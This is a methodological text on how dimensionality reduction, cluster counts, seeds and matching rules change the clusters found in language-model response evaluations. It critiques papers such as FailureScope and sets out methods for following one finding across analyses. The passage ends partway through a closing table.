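Dimensionality reduction can change which groups an algorithm finds, especially when the analyst runs UMAP before a density-based algorithm. The number of clusters, k, mostly sets how finely the analysis divides behavior, so changing it often preserves broad comparisons but changes the percentages. Changing the random seed often has a smaller effect, but analysts have no reason to prefer one seed to another, so any differences it causes are noise.

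### What PCA and UMAP keep and lose

PCA keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most, so it can discard the direction that captures a behavior. In the last section's example, changing a response's topic moved its embedding by 0.6, and changing its tone from frank to flattering moved it by 0.2. The variance of the four responses is therefore 0.09 along the topic direction and 0.01 along the tone direction. An analyst who keeps only the first component retains 90% of the variance but can no longer distinguish flattering responses from frank ones.

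PCA projects the vectors onto fewer directions, which can shorten the distance between two texts but never lengthen it. Two groups that are far apart after PCA are therefore at least as far apart in the full vectors. But groups that are far apart in the full vectors can end up close together after PCA, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues could find more clusters of metaphors in the full vectors than a two-dimensional plot had suggested. PCA also leaves vectors of unequal length, so the choice between cosine and Euclidean distance matters again.

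UMAP offers no such guarantee about gaps. It lists each text's nearest neighbors and turns each distance d into a link strength,

exp(−(d − ρ)/σ),

where ρ is the distance to the text's nearest neighbor. UMAP picks σ separately for each text so that its link strengths add up to a fixed total. The nearest neighbor therefore always gets a strength of 1, whether it is a near-copy or barely related. To make the layout, UMAP then pulls linked texts together and pushes random pairs apart.

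UMAP removes much of the difference between crowded and sparse regions. HDBSCAN uses that difference to find clusters, so when it runs after UMAP, some of the dense regions it finds are artifacts of UMAP.

The neighbor count, 15 by default, sets how local the links are. With very few neighbors, the network of links can split into pieces, which UMAP then pushes apart, so one continuous group appears as several. With many neighbors, the layout may absorb a small group into a larger one. For example, if the count is 100 and only 30 responses show a behavior, each of them must also link to about 70 responses that don't.

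The minimum distance sets how tightly the layout may pack texts. A value near zero produces dense clumps that HDBSCAN separates easily, including ones that arose by chance. A larger value spreads the texts out until neighboring groups touch, and HDBSCAN may merge them.

The last setting is the number of output dimensions. Two dimensions often don't leave enough room to place a group next to every other group it resembles, so UMAP must split some groups or put unrelated ones side by side. Analysts who cluster the output usually keep more dimensions, such as 5 or 30.

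### Reducing for a picture and reducing before clustering

If the analyst clusters the full vectors and uses UMAP only to draw a map, UMAP cannot change the partition. Clio works this way, as does *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026), which clusters descriptions of American metropolitan areas. The multiverse analysis then doesn't need to vary UMAP's settings, unless somebody uses the map as evidence that the clusters are real.

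Other pipelines cluster the reduced vectors. The best known is BERTopic, a package that chains an embedder, UMAP and HDBSCAN. In these pipelines, every UMAP setting is an analysis choice. A silhouette score calculated on UMAP's output also measures how well UMAP separated the groups, and they can be much better separated there than in the original vectors.

Whether to reduce before clustering depends mainly on the clustering algorithm. In *Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance*, Assani Amate, Lounissi and colleagues (2026) used 1,165 synthetic and 20 real datasets, all with known groups. They clustered each dataset with all its dimensions and again after five kinds of reduction, keeping 50% of the dimensions, 25%, or k − 1, where k is the true number of groups. (The centers of k groups span at most k − 1 dimensions, so in the ideal case reducing to k −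 1 keeps everything that separates the groups.) They used the ARI to compare each partition with the known groups.

The table gives the average change in ARI after reduction to k − 1 dimensions. Kernel PCA is a variant of PCA that can follow curved shapes. A Gaussian mixture models each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud, and OPTICS is a density-based method related to HDBSCAN.

| Clustering algorithm | PCA, synthetic data | PCA, real data | Kernel PCA, synthetic data | Kernel PCA, real data |
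|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Hierarchical | +0.19 | +0.03 | +0.36 | +0.11 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| OPTICS | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.27 | +0.15 |

PCA did not help k-means. For Gaussian mixtures on real data, all five reduction methods lowered the average at all three sizes, by 0.03 to 0.06. PCA and kernel PCA helped the density-based algorithm on both kinds of data, probably because density is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

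Effects on particular kinds of data can be much larger than the averages, and they go in both directions. Isomap, which like UMAP starts from lists of neighbors, changed the average ARI for k-means on synthetic data by only 0.01. But it raised the ARI from 0.63 to 0.85 on one family of these datasets and lowered it from 0.91 to 0.43 on another. An analyst with unlabeled responses cannot know which family the responses resemble.

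Assani Amate and colleagues left out UMAP because it is random and sensitive to its settings, but I think those are the best reasons to test it.

 

They also tested no text embeddings, and none of their datasets had more than 200 dimensions. They gave every algorithm except OPTICS the true number of groups, which nobody has in a behavioral evaluation. For OPTICS, they kept the settings whose cluster count came closest to that number.

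In simulations cited by Assani Amate and colleagues, Dalmaijer and colleagues found that k-means and hierarchical clustering did about as well with UMAP as without it, while HDBSCAN did much better with it. The table shows the same pattern. Leaving the vectors unreduced is a reasonable default for k-means. Reduction often helps with HDBSCAN, but an analyst who uses it has to show that the findings don't depend on UMAP's settings.

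### Why methods for choosing k disagree

The number of clusters determines how finely the analysis divides a behavior. With k = 2, k-means might separate refusals from answers. With k = 10, it might separate curt refusals from apologetic ones, and with k = 50, apologetic refusals that mention a hotline from those that don't. All three partitions can be accurate, but only the second directly gives the share of apologetic refusals.

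People also agree less about finer categories. Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, sorted about 270,000 Reddit posts and comments on AI in education into 18 topics and arranged those in five broader groups. Two people checked 583 of the posts and chose the same topic 43.4% of the time and the same broad group 62.3% of the time. Fewer categories make agreement by chance more likely, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, also rose from 0.38 to 0.53. Yüce and colleagues therefore based their interpretation on the broad groups. A behavioral evaluation could use the same test to rule out cluster counts that are too high.

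Most analysts instead use a formula to choose the number of clusters, k, and the formulas apply different criteria. The elbow method plots the variance left inside the clusters against k. That variance always falls as k rises, so the analyst looks for the point where the curve bends. The gap statistic compares the logarithm of the same quantity with its expected value for data spread evenly over the same range. The silhouette score is higher when clusters are compact compared with their distance from the nearest other cluster.

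Suppose the responses lie along a line in four groups of equal size: curt refusals around 0, apologetic refusals around 2, short answers around 10 and long answers around 12. Each group spreads evenly over a width of 1.2.

| k | Variance left inside clusters | Silhouette | Gap statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1 | undefined | −0.59 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 2.02 |

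The silhouette score is highest at two clusters, because refusals and answers are much farther apart than the two kinds of refusal. The elbow is also at two. The gap statistic is highest at four, but the usual rule is to choose the smallest k that k + 1 doesn't clearly beat, which gives two. The rules disagree because the data have structure at two levels, and each rule gives the number of clusters at one of them. Noise plays no part, because the four groups don't overlap.

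Miller and Alexander (2025) point out in *Moving Past Single Metrics* that measures of compactness tend to favor many clusters and measures of separation few. The silhouette score peaked at k = 2 for the scenarios in the psychological-risk study, but this may only mean that the broadest division is the cleanest.

HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size controls how fine-grained the clusters are. Yüce and colleagues also ran BERTopic on their posts with a minimum of 541, so a theme with 500 posts could not form its own cluster. They did six runs, requesting from 10 to 15 topics. HDBSCAN found twelve clusters when they requested twelve topics. In each of the other five runs it found six, which left five usable topics.

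They describe the six-cluster and twelve-cluster results as two stable states of the data. However, BERTopic uses the requested number only after HDBSCAN has finished, to merge clusters if there are too many. The request can't explain either the six clusters or the twelve. The five identical runs used the same seed and settings, so they count as one result. Something else must have differed in the sixth run, and it doubled the number of clusters and raised the number of unassigned posts from 3,956 to 14,015.

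### What survives a change of k

Miller and Alexander embedded 30,000 short biographies of Twitter users with MiniLM and fitted a separate Gaussian mixture for each cluster count from 1 to 20. They compared successive partitions using adjusted mutual information, a version of normalized mutual information that corrects for chance. The scores were generally between 0.7 and 0.8.

They also calculated the largest share of each new cluster that came from a single cluster at the previous k. This share averaged above 80% for most values of k, and 8 of the roughly 200 clusters drew less than half of their members from one predecessor. Clusters with names like "MAGA" and "Patriot" persisted from k = 6 to k = 11, while one named "Soulful Truths Matter" drew at most 26% of its members from any one predecessor. Raising k mostly split existing clusters, even though the algorithm started afresh each time.

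Comparing neighboring values of k is a lenient test, though. Going from 19 clusters to 20 requires only one new division, and small changes at each step can add up to a large one between k = 5 and k = 20. At low k, it is also easy for a cluster to get a high share of its members from a single predecessor. With only two predecessors, every new cluster gets at least half its members from one of them.

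For an evaluation, a stable finding matters more than stable clusters. Freyaldenhoven tested a finding directly by checking whether metropolitan areas in the same cluster had similar employment responses over the ten years after a shock. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a 500-word economic history of each of 363 areas, and k-means clustered the histories using five different embeddings. Two benchmarks clustered the areas without text, one using ten statistics from 1970, such as industry mix and education, and the other using the errors of a simple employment model.

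Comparing results across different numbers of clusters requires a baseline that changes with the number, because more groups explain more of the variance even if they are random. If n areas are assigned at random to k groups, the groups explain (k − 1)/(n − 1) of the variance on average. For 363 areas, this is 1.1% with five groups and 2.5% with ten. Freyaldenhoven estimated the baseline by shuffling the cluster labels 2,000 times. With five clusters, the text-based groupings explained 18.8% to 28.3% of the variance, or 17 to 26 times the baseline. Groupings based on the 1970 statistics explained 15.5 times the baseline, and those based on the model errors explained 12.6 times.

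Freyaldenhoven then repeated the analysis with 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 clusters. Across five embeddings and seven values of k, text-based groupings beat those based on model errors in 34 of 35 comparisons and those based on the 1970 statistics in 28. A text-based grouping came first at every k. The broad claim held, but every embedding lost to the 1970 statistics at one or two values of k, so an analyst who tried only one combination of embedding and k could have reported the opposite.

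The ranking of the embeddings changed with the number of clusters, k. A simple factorization of word counts led at k = 3, 4 and 8, a small Word2Vec model trained on the histories led at 5 and 10, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large led at 2. A paper that tested only k = 5 would have named Word2Vec the best embedding, even though that result depended on the choice of k.

The sweep could not detect a flaw common to every value of k. One possible flaw of this kind is that the histories cover 1979 to 2019, almost the same period as the employment data, so they may describe the patterns they are supposed to predict. Freyaldenhoven acknowledges this and tests how much it matters by replacing the 1970 statistics with later ones. Statistics from 2000 did about 20% better, a smaller lead than most of the text-based groupings had.

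Freyaldenhoven chose five clusters as a compromise between interpretability and flexibility, and does not claim to have recovered five real types of city. There was no sharp elbow to indicate a cluster count, and 77% to 90% of the variance in the embeddings remained within the five clusters.

### Random seeds

K-means stops as soon as every text is closest to the center of its own cluster, and more than one partition can meet that condition. In the flattery example, splitting the four responses by topic gives the lowest sum of squares. But if k-means starts with one center midway between the two flattering responses and the other midway between the two frank ones, each response is 0.3 from its own center and 0.36 from the other, so the algorithm stops there. Most software runs k-means from several starting points and keeps the result with the lowest sum of squares, which here would discard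 the only run that separated the flattering responses from the frank ones.

Freyaldenhoven gives a condition under which the true grouping is one of the points where k-means can stop. Let D be the smallest distance between the centers of any two true groups, and suppose every text lies within D/4 of its own center. The mean of each group also lies within D/4 of that center, so every text is less than D/2 from the mean of its own group. By the same reasoning, it is more than D/2 from every other mean, so k-means would leave the true grouping unchanged. Even then, k-means started at random may stop at a different grouping. The city histories don't meet the condition, and I expect few sets of model responses would.

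Restarts help if one solution is clearly the best. Freyaldenhoven ran k-means from 500 starting points on one of the Word2Vec embeddings, and the partitions still fell into two almost equally good families as the embedding's dimension varied. One family separated employment patterns twice as well as the other. Two other embeddings gave nearly constant results from 10 to 200 dimensions.

In pipelines like BERTopic, most of the randomness comes from UMAP, since HDBSCAN has no random start. Yüce and colleagues fixed UMAP's seed at 42 and did not measure how well BERTopic runs with different seeds agree. They used BERTopic only as a check on their preferred method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which infers topics from word counts. The unexplained run with twelve clusters suggests that agreement between runs could be poor, but one run is weak evidence.

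They did vary the seed for LDA. After they matched topics across seeds, the word lists of paired topics had an average overlap of about 0.34 (shared words divided by all distinct words in the two lists). Two lists of equal length with that overlap share about half their words. The published seed also scored 1.7 standard deviations above the average seed on topic coherence, a measure of how well a topic's words go together, so that seed alone would make the topics look more coherent than they were on average.

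Miller and Alexander had better results with Gaussian mixtures on unreduced MiniLM vectors. Agreement with the original partition remained high across 100 other seeds, for every number of clusters they tried.

Variation between seeds also provides a baseline for judging the other choices. An ARI of 0.7 between the partitions from two embedders is evidence of an embedder effect only if two seeds with the same embedder agree more closely than that. If the seeds also give 0.7, the comparison shows no effect of the embedder. Fixing the seed makes an analysis reproducible, but it hides this variation.

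### FailureScope, choice by choice

*FailureScope* depends on nearly all of these choices and reports enough detail to follow them. The paper starts with 2,664 benchmark tasks and 18 models and keeps the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models failed. Each task gets two unit-length vectors, one for the meaning of its text and one for which models passed it. The paper weights the first by α and the second by 1 − α, joins them, reduces the result to 30 dimensions with UMAP and clusters it with HDBSCAN.

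The squared distance between two tasks is α² times the squared distance in meaning plus (1 − α)² times the squared distance in pass/fail record. At the published weight of α = 0.1, these factors are 0.01 and 0.81, so the record counts 81 times as much as the meaning.

| Weight on meaning (α) | Clusters | Tasks left as noise | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 (published) | 25 | 3.0% | 0.119 |
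| 0.3 | 14 | 23.7% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 26.2% | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 16.4% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 15 | 45.2% | 0.09 |

The silhouette score cannot have determined the choice of α, as the paper says it did, because weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.5 all score higher than the published weight of 0.1, and 0.3 scores more than twice as high. The published weight does give the most clusters, the least noise and the highest share of clusters that mix benchmarks, and any of these could be a good reason to choose it. But an analyst who followed the stated rule would have reported 14 kinds of failure instead of 25.

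How missing data is handled matters about as much. More than half of the pass/fail entries were missing, and the paper filled each gap with that model's average. Filling the gaps in three other ways, or leaving them unfilled, gave 10 to 14 clusters and silhouette scores of 0.56 to 0.78. The published cluster count is the highest in both comparisons.

In an appendix, varying HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size gives 7 to 10 clusters, with 9 at the published setting. These counts precede the last step, which splits one oversized cluster in two and so can turn 9 clusters into 10, but not into 25. A different dimensionality reduction in the appendix might explain the gap, since the main text describes UMAP with PCA as a fallback, while the algorithm listing has PCA. If so, switching from PCA to UMAP more than doubled the number of clusters.

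A rerun of the published analysis produced 23 clusters and a silhouette of 0.140. The paper attributes the difference to HDBSCAN's sensitivity to seeding, but UMAP or a change in software is a more likely cause. Without an ARI between the two partitions, we can't tell whether a few small clusters merged or hundreds of tasks changed clusters. The paper reports an ARI of 0.99 from resampling the tasks, but it held the embedding fixed, so that figure doesn't measure how much the clusters changed in the rerun.

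The paper uses a permutation test to show that a silhouette this low still reflects real structure. It shuffles each model's results among the tasks, which preserves the model's pass rate but means that models fail on the same tasks only by chance. It then rebuilds the vectors and recalculates the silhouette with the cluster labels from the rerun. Over 1,000 shuffles, the average silhouette was −0.085 with a standard deviation of 0.011, and no shuffle reached 0.140 (p < 0.001).

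The algorithm chooses labels to fit the real data but is never rerun on the shuffled data, so even data without clusters would usually pass such a test. For example, if points spread evenly along a line are split at the middle, the two halves have an average silhouette of about 0.63, although the cut is arbitrary. Shuffling the positions while keeping the labels lowers the silhouette to about zero, so the split appears highly significant.

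A fair permutation test would rerun UMAP and HDBSCAN on each shuffled dataset and compare the best silhouette scores the pipeline finds. The paper rejects this because 1,000 reruns would use most of its computing budget, but 99 reruns would be enough to reach p = 0.01.

Even the fair version would test a weak hypothesis, because shuffling each model's results separately also removes differences in difficulty that all the models share. All four leading models failed 836 of the 1,253 tasks, so the real data would differ from shuffled data even if difficulty were the only thing the tasks had in common. For the test to support 25 kinds of failure, the shuffling would need to preserve each task's overall difficulty.

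The paper's better evidence comes from holding out each of the 18 models in turn, rebuilding the clusters from the other 17, and using a small sample of tasks to rank the clusters by how badly the held-out model did on them. With 50 tasks chosen by cluster, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one (Kendall's tau), compared with 0.34 for random tasks and 0.64 for tasks spread evenly over the benchmarks. With 100 tasks, spreading them over the benchmarks did slightly better than choosing them by cluster (0.76 against 0.74).

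This suggests that the clusters contain information that carries over to new models, though choosing tasks by cluster has a built-in advantage when the goal is to rank clusters. The method takes at least three tasks from every cluster, so 25 clusters would require 75 tasks. The result with 50 tasks therefore probably rests on a coarser partition than the published one, and it doesn't support the choice of 25 clusters in particular.

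## How can one finding be followed when every analysis draws different clusters?

When an analyst uses a regression to estimate the effect of prompt length on refusals, adding a control variable or dropping an outlier may change the estimate, but the coefficient still refers to prompt length. A cluster's number is arbitrary and doesn't identify the cluster across analyses. With another embedder, cluster 7 may contain different responses, and its old members may be in three other clusters. An analyst who wants to know whether a finding holds in 40 specifications first needs a rule for locating it in each of them.

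The analyst can match clusters by the responses they share, follow a set of hand-labelled responses, use a statistic that doesn't refer to any particular cluster, or write a definition based on the cluster and recount the behavior. All four methods are safer than matching clusters by name.

### Why names are not enough

Language models name a fixed set of clusters fairly consistently. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B to label visual clusters and sort them into types of situation. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B labelled the same clusters, their groupings agreed with Qwen's at an ARI of 0.86 and 0.81, respectively. *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)* (2025) used a small Llama model to name topics in people's accounts of stroboscopic light, and found that repeated attempts changed the wording but not the meaning.

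The naming prompt can matter more than the model. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) named clusters of papers in four fields, running each setting ten times. They measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of these names and of the names from their full prompt. Dropping the instruction to act as a librarian left the average at about 0.97, and switching from GPT-4o to GPT-3.5 lowered it to about 0.95. Showing the model only the titles of the most cited papers lowered it to about 0.92, partly because those papers were often unrepresentative of their cluster. The same could happen in a behavioral evaluation that names each cluster from its most striking responses.

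These studies all kept the clusters fixed, whereas a multiverse analysis changes them. Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models*, asked ChatGPT and 39 people to name clusters of Twitter biographies, including some clusters filled at random. ChatGPT could answer "None" but still named random clusters. It called one of them "Mixed Political Sentiments" and gave the same name to a cluster produced with an older embedder. The random cluster should contain only about a tenth of the other cluster's members, because each of the ten random clusters holds about a tenth of the biographies. The name fits, but it describes the whole dataset, since the biographies came from people tweeting about Donald Trump.

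People can also give the same cluster different names. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) showed people the main words and some documents from topics in US legislation. One person named a topic "Labor Laws and Protections" and another named it "Individual Protection Laws". An analyst searching for labor laws would have missed the second name.

Names also become less useful as clusters become finer. Miller and Alexander (2025) had Gemini Pro assign biographies to clusters from the names alone, for every number of clusters from 2 to 50, in *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering*. Its accuracy fell as the number of clusters rose. Agreement corrected for chance peaked at around 20 clusters, and with many clusters it was no better than for randomly assembled ones.

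The problem remains when a language model also does the grouping. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025), GPT-4.1 read one interaction at a time and either reused an earlier label or wrote a new one, so the groups depended on the order of the data.

### Matching clusters by overlap

Members are a better guide than names. The analyst picks one specification as the reference and runs the others on the same responses. For a reference cluster R and a cluster C from another specification, the Jaccard index is the number of responses in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them:

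J(R, C) = |R ∩ C| / |R ∪ C|.

The overlap score is 1 for identical clusters and 0 for clusters with no responses in common. The analyst computes it for every pair of clusters, one from each partition, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total score, giving each cluster at most one partner. If one partition has more clusters than the other, the analyst can add empty dummy clusters to the smaller one (Fränti, 2026, *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*). The running time grows with the cube of the number of clusters, which is rarely a problem because there are far fewer clusters than texts. The analyst then rejects any pair that scores below a threshold fixed beforehand and records "no match".

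Suppose the reference specification sorts 1,000 responses into 200 refusals, 500 short answers and 300 long answers. A second specification sets k = 4, and k-means splits the refusals by whether they mention a hotline. The table shows how many responses each old cluster shares with each new one.

| Reference cluster | New cluster 1 (no hotline) | New cluster 2 (hotline) | New cluster 3 | New cluster 4 |
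|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals (200) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Short answers (500) | 0 | 5 | 480 | 15 |
| Long answers (300) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 290 |

The refusals have a Jaccard index of 100/200 = 0.50 with new cluster 1 and 100/205 = 0.49 with new cluster 2, so the algorithm pairs them with cluster 1. The short and long answers have matches at 0.94 and 0.92. An analyst who accepts all three pairs will report that refusals fell from 20% of responses to 10%, although the responses are the same. If the analyst requires an index of at least 0.6, the refusals have no match.

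The analyst should count "no match" as a result and report how often it occurs, because averaging only over the specifications with a match would leave out those that disagree most with the reference.

If a new analysis splits R, the analyst can merge every new cluster that has more than half of its members in R. In the example, new clusters 1 and 2 both qualify. Together they have a Jaccard index of 200/205 = 0.98 with the refusals, and the frequency is 20.5%. But merging makes a match easier to obtain as k rises. If every response were its own cluster, merging would rebuild R perfectly with any embedder. The analyst should therefore apply the same rule to random partitions with the same cluster sizes, and accept a match only if it is clearly better than the matches from those partitions.

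The analyst also has to apply the threshold before pairing the clusters. Suppose reference cluster R has 100 responses. New cluster A contains 68 of them, plus all 32 members of a smaller reference cluster S, and new cluster B contains the other 32 members of R. R and A have a Jaccard index of 68/132 = 0.52. But R and B have an index of 0.32, as do S and A, so the Hungarian algorithm chooses those two pairs for their higher total of 0.64. Both pairs then fail a threshold of 0.5, and the analyst loses a match that would have passed. Setting every value below the threshold to zero before the pairing prevents this. If the threshold is above 0.5, the analyst doesn't need the algorithm, because two clusters with an index above 0.5 each have more than half of their members in the other, so no cluster can have two such matches.

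*Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017) used the Hungarian algorithm to pair topics from repeated runs one-to-one by their most important words. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) used the same approach to choose 20 topics. With 40 topics, sleep problems, stroke and stem cells each got their own topic, and one-to-one matching handles this kind of change badly. *Adaptive Evolutionary Clustering* (2011) matches clusters over time but leaves splits and mergers to other methods.

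The specification that first produced a finding is a natural reference, but matching against it alone will miss any cluster it lacks, even one that appears in every other specification. *Visualizing Topic Uncertainty in Topic Modelling* (2023), which matched 1,000 runs of a topic model, proposes using each run as the reference in turn. *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability* (2020) instead selects the run most similar to the others on average.

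Density-based algorithms add another decision, because they leave some points unassigned. *Cities cluster into growth regimes that propagate shocks* (2026) compared k-means with HDBSCAN, which left 3,754 of 8,808 urban areas as noise. For the main comparison, the researchers assigned each of these areas to the nearest k-means center. K-means assigns areas the same way, so this step favors agreement between the two methods. The researchers also checked the stricter rule of counting noise as disagreement, which is the better default for a behavioral evaluation.

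### Following hand-labelled responses

Overlap can show that a cluster recurs, but not that it captures the behavior of interest. To show that it does, the analyst needs anchors, which are hand-labelled responses.

Before looking at any clusters, two people label a random sample of, say, 300 responses as flattering or not. Suppose 60 are flattering. For each specification, the analyst finds the cluster that contains the most of those 60 and reports its recall (the share of the 60 that it contains) and its precision (the share of its labelled responses that are flattering).

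| Best cluster in the specification | Flattering anchors | Other labelled responses | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | 58 | 192 | 97% | 23% |
| k = 10 | 45 | 15 | 75% | 75% |
| k = 30 | 25 | 2 | 42% | 93% |

The analyst can see that the cluster shrinks by more than half between k = 10 and k = 30 because it becomes narrower and purer, not because flattery becomes rarer. At k = 3, the cluster holds nearly all the flattery because it holds most of the responses, and its precision is barely above the 20% that a random group would have.

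Labelling 300 responses at a minute each takes each person five hours, and the same labels work for every specification. They also give an estimate of the behavior's frequency without clustering, since 60 out of 300 is 20%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. So anchors are most useful for checking whether the clusters find the behavior at all.

The method works badly for rare behaviors. If one response in 200 is flattering, a random sample of 300 will contain one or two. The analyst can search for more, but a keyword search will mostly find the easy cases, and precision measured on the enriched sample will overstate precision on the full dataset. The analyst can also plant known examples. To test methods for finding correlations, Jiang, Sun and colleagues added ten generated texts with odd combinations of features, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, to 990 ordinary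 texts. Their sparse-autoencoder method found the planted combinations. A language model reading the corpus found them in only some of ten random orderings of the texts. Planted texts are probably easier to find than real ones, so a failure to find them is more informative than a success.

Older measures of clustering quality use the same idea. The F measure, which Fränti reviews, pairs each known class with its best cluster and combines precision and recall into one number. *J-Score* (2021) uses the Jaccard index and also pairs each cluster with its best class, so surplus clusters lower the score. Keeping precision and recall separate is better for a multiverse analysis, because a single number would hide whether the cluster had split or merged with another.

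Mergers happen in practice. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) compared the error types that people and a language model found in model outputs. On a dataset of pizza orders, people distinguished "Wrong topping" from "Wrong variables", while the language model put both under "Entity Mislabeling". An analyst following anchors for wrong toppings would have seen high recall and low precision in that merged category.

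### Statistics that need no matching

Some claims concern whole models, so the analyst doesn't have to locate any one cluster. If the claim is that four models respond differently, the question becomes how well a response's cluster predicts which model wrote it. Mutual information measures this:

I = Σ p(c, m) log [p(c, m) / (p(c) p(m))].

Here p(c, m) is the share of all responses that are in cluster c and come from model m, p(c) and p(m) are the overall shares of that cluster and that model, and the sum runs over every combination of cluster and model. The result is zero if every cluster has the same mix of models. Renumbering the clusters doesn't change it, and neither does splitting the refusals by hotline if the two parts have the same mix of models.

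However, the score rises by chance as the number of clusters grows. With n responses, k clusters and M models, it averages roughly (k − 1)(M − 1)/2n, using natural logarithms, when the clusters are unrelated to the models. For 1,000 responses from four models, this is 0.006 at k = 5 and about 0.07 at k = 50. The analyst therefore shuffles the model names among the responses to each prompt, recomputes the score, repeats this 1,000 times and subtracts the average from the original score. Each k needs its own correction, as Freyaldenhoven did for the groups of metropolitan areas. Unlike in *FailureScope*, the clusters can stay fixed during the shuffling, because the clustering algorithm never saw the model names.

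The best-known method of this kind is *MAUVE* (2021), which scores how close machine-written text is to human text. It embeds both, clusters them together with k-means, and compares how often text from each source falls in each cluster. Replacing k-means with either of two other ways of dividing the embedding space changed the scores but hardly changed the ranking of the text generators, with rank correlations of at least 0.99.

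MAUVE's score is less dependable. *SOL* (2026) found that, for one model and one dataset, the score changed with the number of samples and clusters. With the usual choice of one cluster per ten samples, it was still changing at 5,000 samples. A multiverse analysis should therefore compare rankings or differences from the shuffled baseline, and keep the sample size the same.

This kind of statistic takes little compute and needs no labels, but it can't identify which behavior differs. It also depends on what the embedder captures. In one of *SOL*'s tests, MAUVE failed to detect random tokens at the beginning of a text. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that the clusters were sensitive to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface changes. Embeddings also pick up writing style, so a high score may reflect style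 alone. Rare behaviors barely affect the statistic. If two models differ in only 1% of their responses, the clusters will predict which model wrote a response barely better than chance, even if that 1% is dangerous.

### Counting the behavior again in new responses

The analyst can also treat the cluster as a hypothesis. This takes more work than the other methods, but only this method gives a frequency that means the same thing in every specification.

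The analyst reads the cluster and writes a definition that someone else could apply, such as "the response declines to help and offers no alternative". People label a few hundred responses by that definition, and the analyst checks a language-model judge or a trained classifier against their labels. The analyst then uses the judge or classifier to count the behavior in responses that were not used in the clustering, preferably responses to new prompts.

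The judge's mistakes bias the count. Let q₁ be the share of real cases that the judge recognizes and q₀ the share of other responses that it correctly rejects. If the judge flags a share p of the responses, the corrected frequency is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias with a judge for which q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. This judge flags 90% of the real cases and 30% of everything else, so if the true frequency is 20%, it flags 42% of all responses. The formula gives (0.42 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.20, the true value. When the judge is little better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in q₀ and q₁ make the correction useless.

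The correction can also widen a false difference between models. Suppose two models both flatter in 20% of responses, and the judge detects 90% of the flattery from each. It wrongly flags 5% of the first model's other responses and 15% of the second's, perhaps because the second is more effusive. The raw rates are then 22% and 30%. An analyst who corrects both with the average false-positive rate of 10% gets 15% and 25%, which widens the gap from 8 points to 10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against sharing one calibration across models without a justification.

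*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this procedure to compare a model before and after an intervention. The method groups prompts by topic, using k-means if the dataset has no categories, and collects responses from both versions. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and writes a hypothesis describing a difference. A second model scores how well each held-out response fits that description, without being shown which version wrote it. A hypothesis passes if the scores separate the two versions after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The method costs about $0.09 per hypothesis.

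In a test with 36 planted personas, the pipeline recovered the persona in every run. The hypotheses also held up outside the group of prompts that produced them. The second model scored a random pair of responses in the right order 94% of the time within that group and 88% of the time in other groups. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 hypotheses about persona-style prompts passed, which suggests that the procedure isn't prone to false positives.

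Pope and colleagues point out that a hypothesis can pass the test even if parts of it are false. Their hypotheses often bundle several differences, because extra clues help the second model distinguish the versions. One hypothesis combines narrative asides, contradictory claims and the endorsement of problematic statements. An analyst who wants a frequency has to separate these differences and count each one.

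Other studies use parts of the approach. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, used LLooM, a tool that turns each cluster into a concept with a question for deciding whether a document fits it. A language model then scores every document on every concept, so a document can belong to several. Jiang, Sun and colleagues had a judge check every response for each proposed difference, and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. They measured this difference on the same responses that had suggested it, which tends to exaggerate it and could be avoided by using fresh responses.

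Writing the definition is the weakest step. In Hoyle and colleagues' study, people named a category after reading seven documents and then rated how well other documents fitted it. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.80 for clusters made from Wikipedia's own categories, 0.55 to 0.71 for topics that three algorithms found in Wikipedia, and 0.31 to 0.37 for topics in legislation. People disagreed most about topics that were broad or mixed several themes. If two readers of a cluster write different definitions, the analyst should count both behaviors.

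Once a judge counts how often the behavior occurs, the embedder and k affect only whether the analyst notices it, not its measured frequency. The multiverse analysis then only has to count how many specifications produce a cluster that would have led to the same definition.

### Which method suits which claim

| Claim | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| A behavior exists | Read the responses, then use overlap or anchors to see how many specifications would have revealed them |
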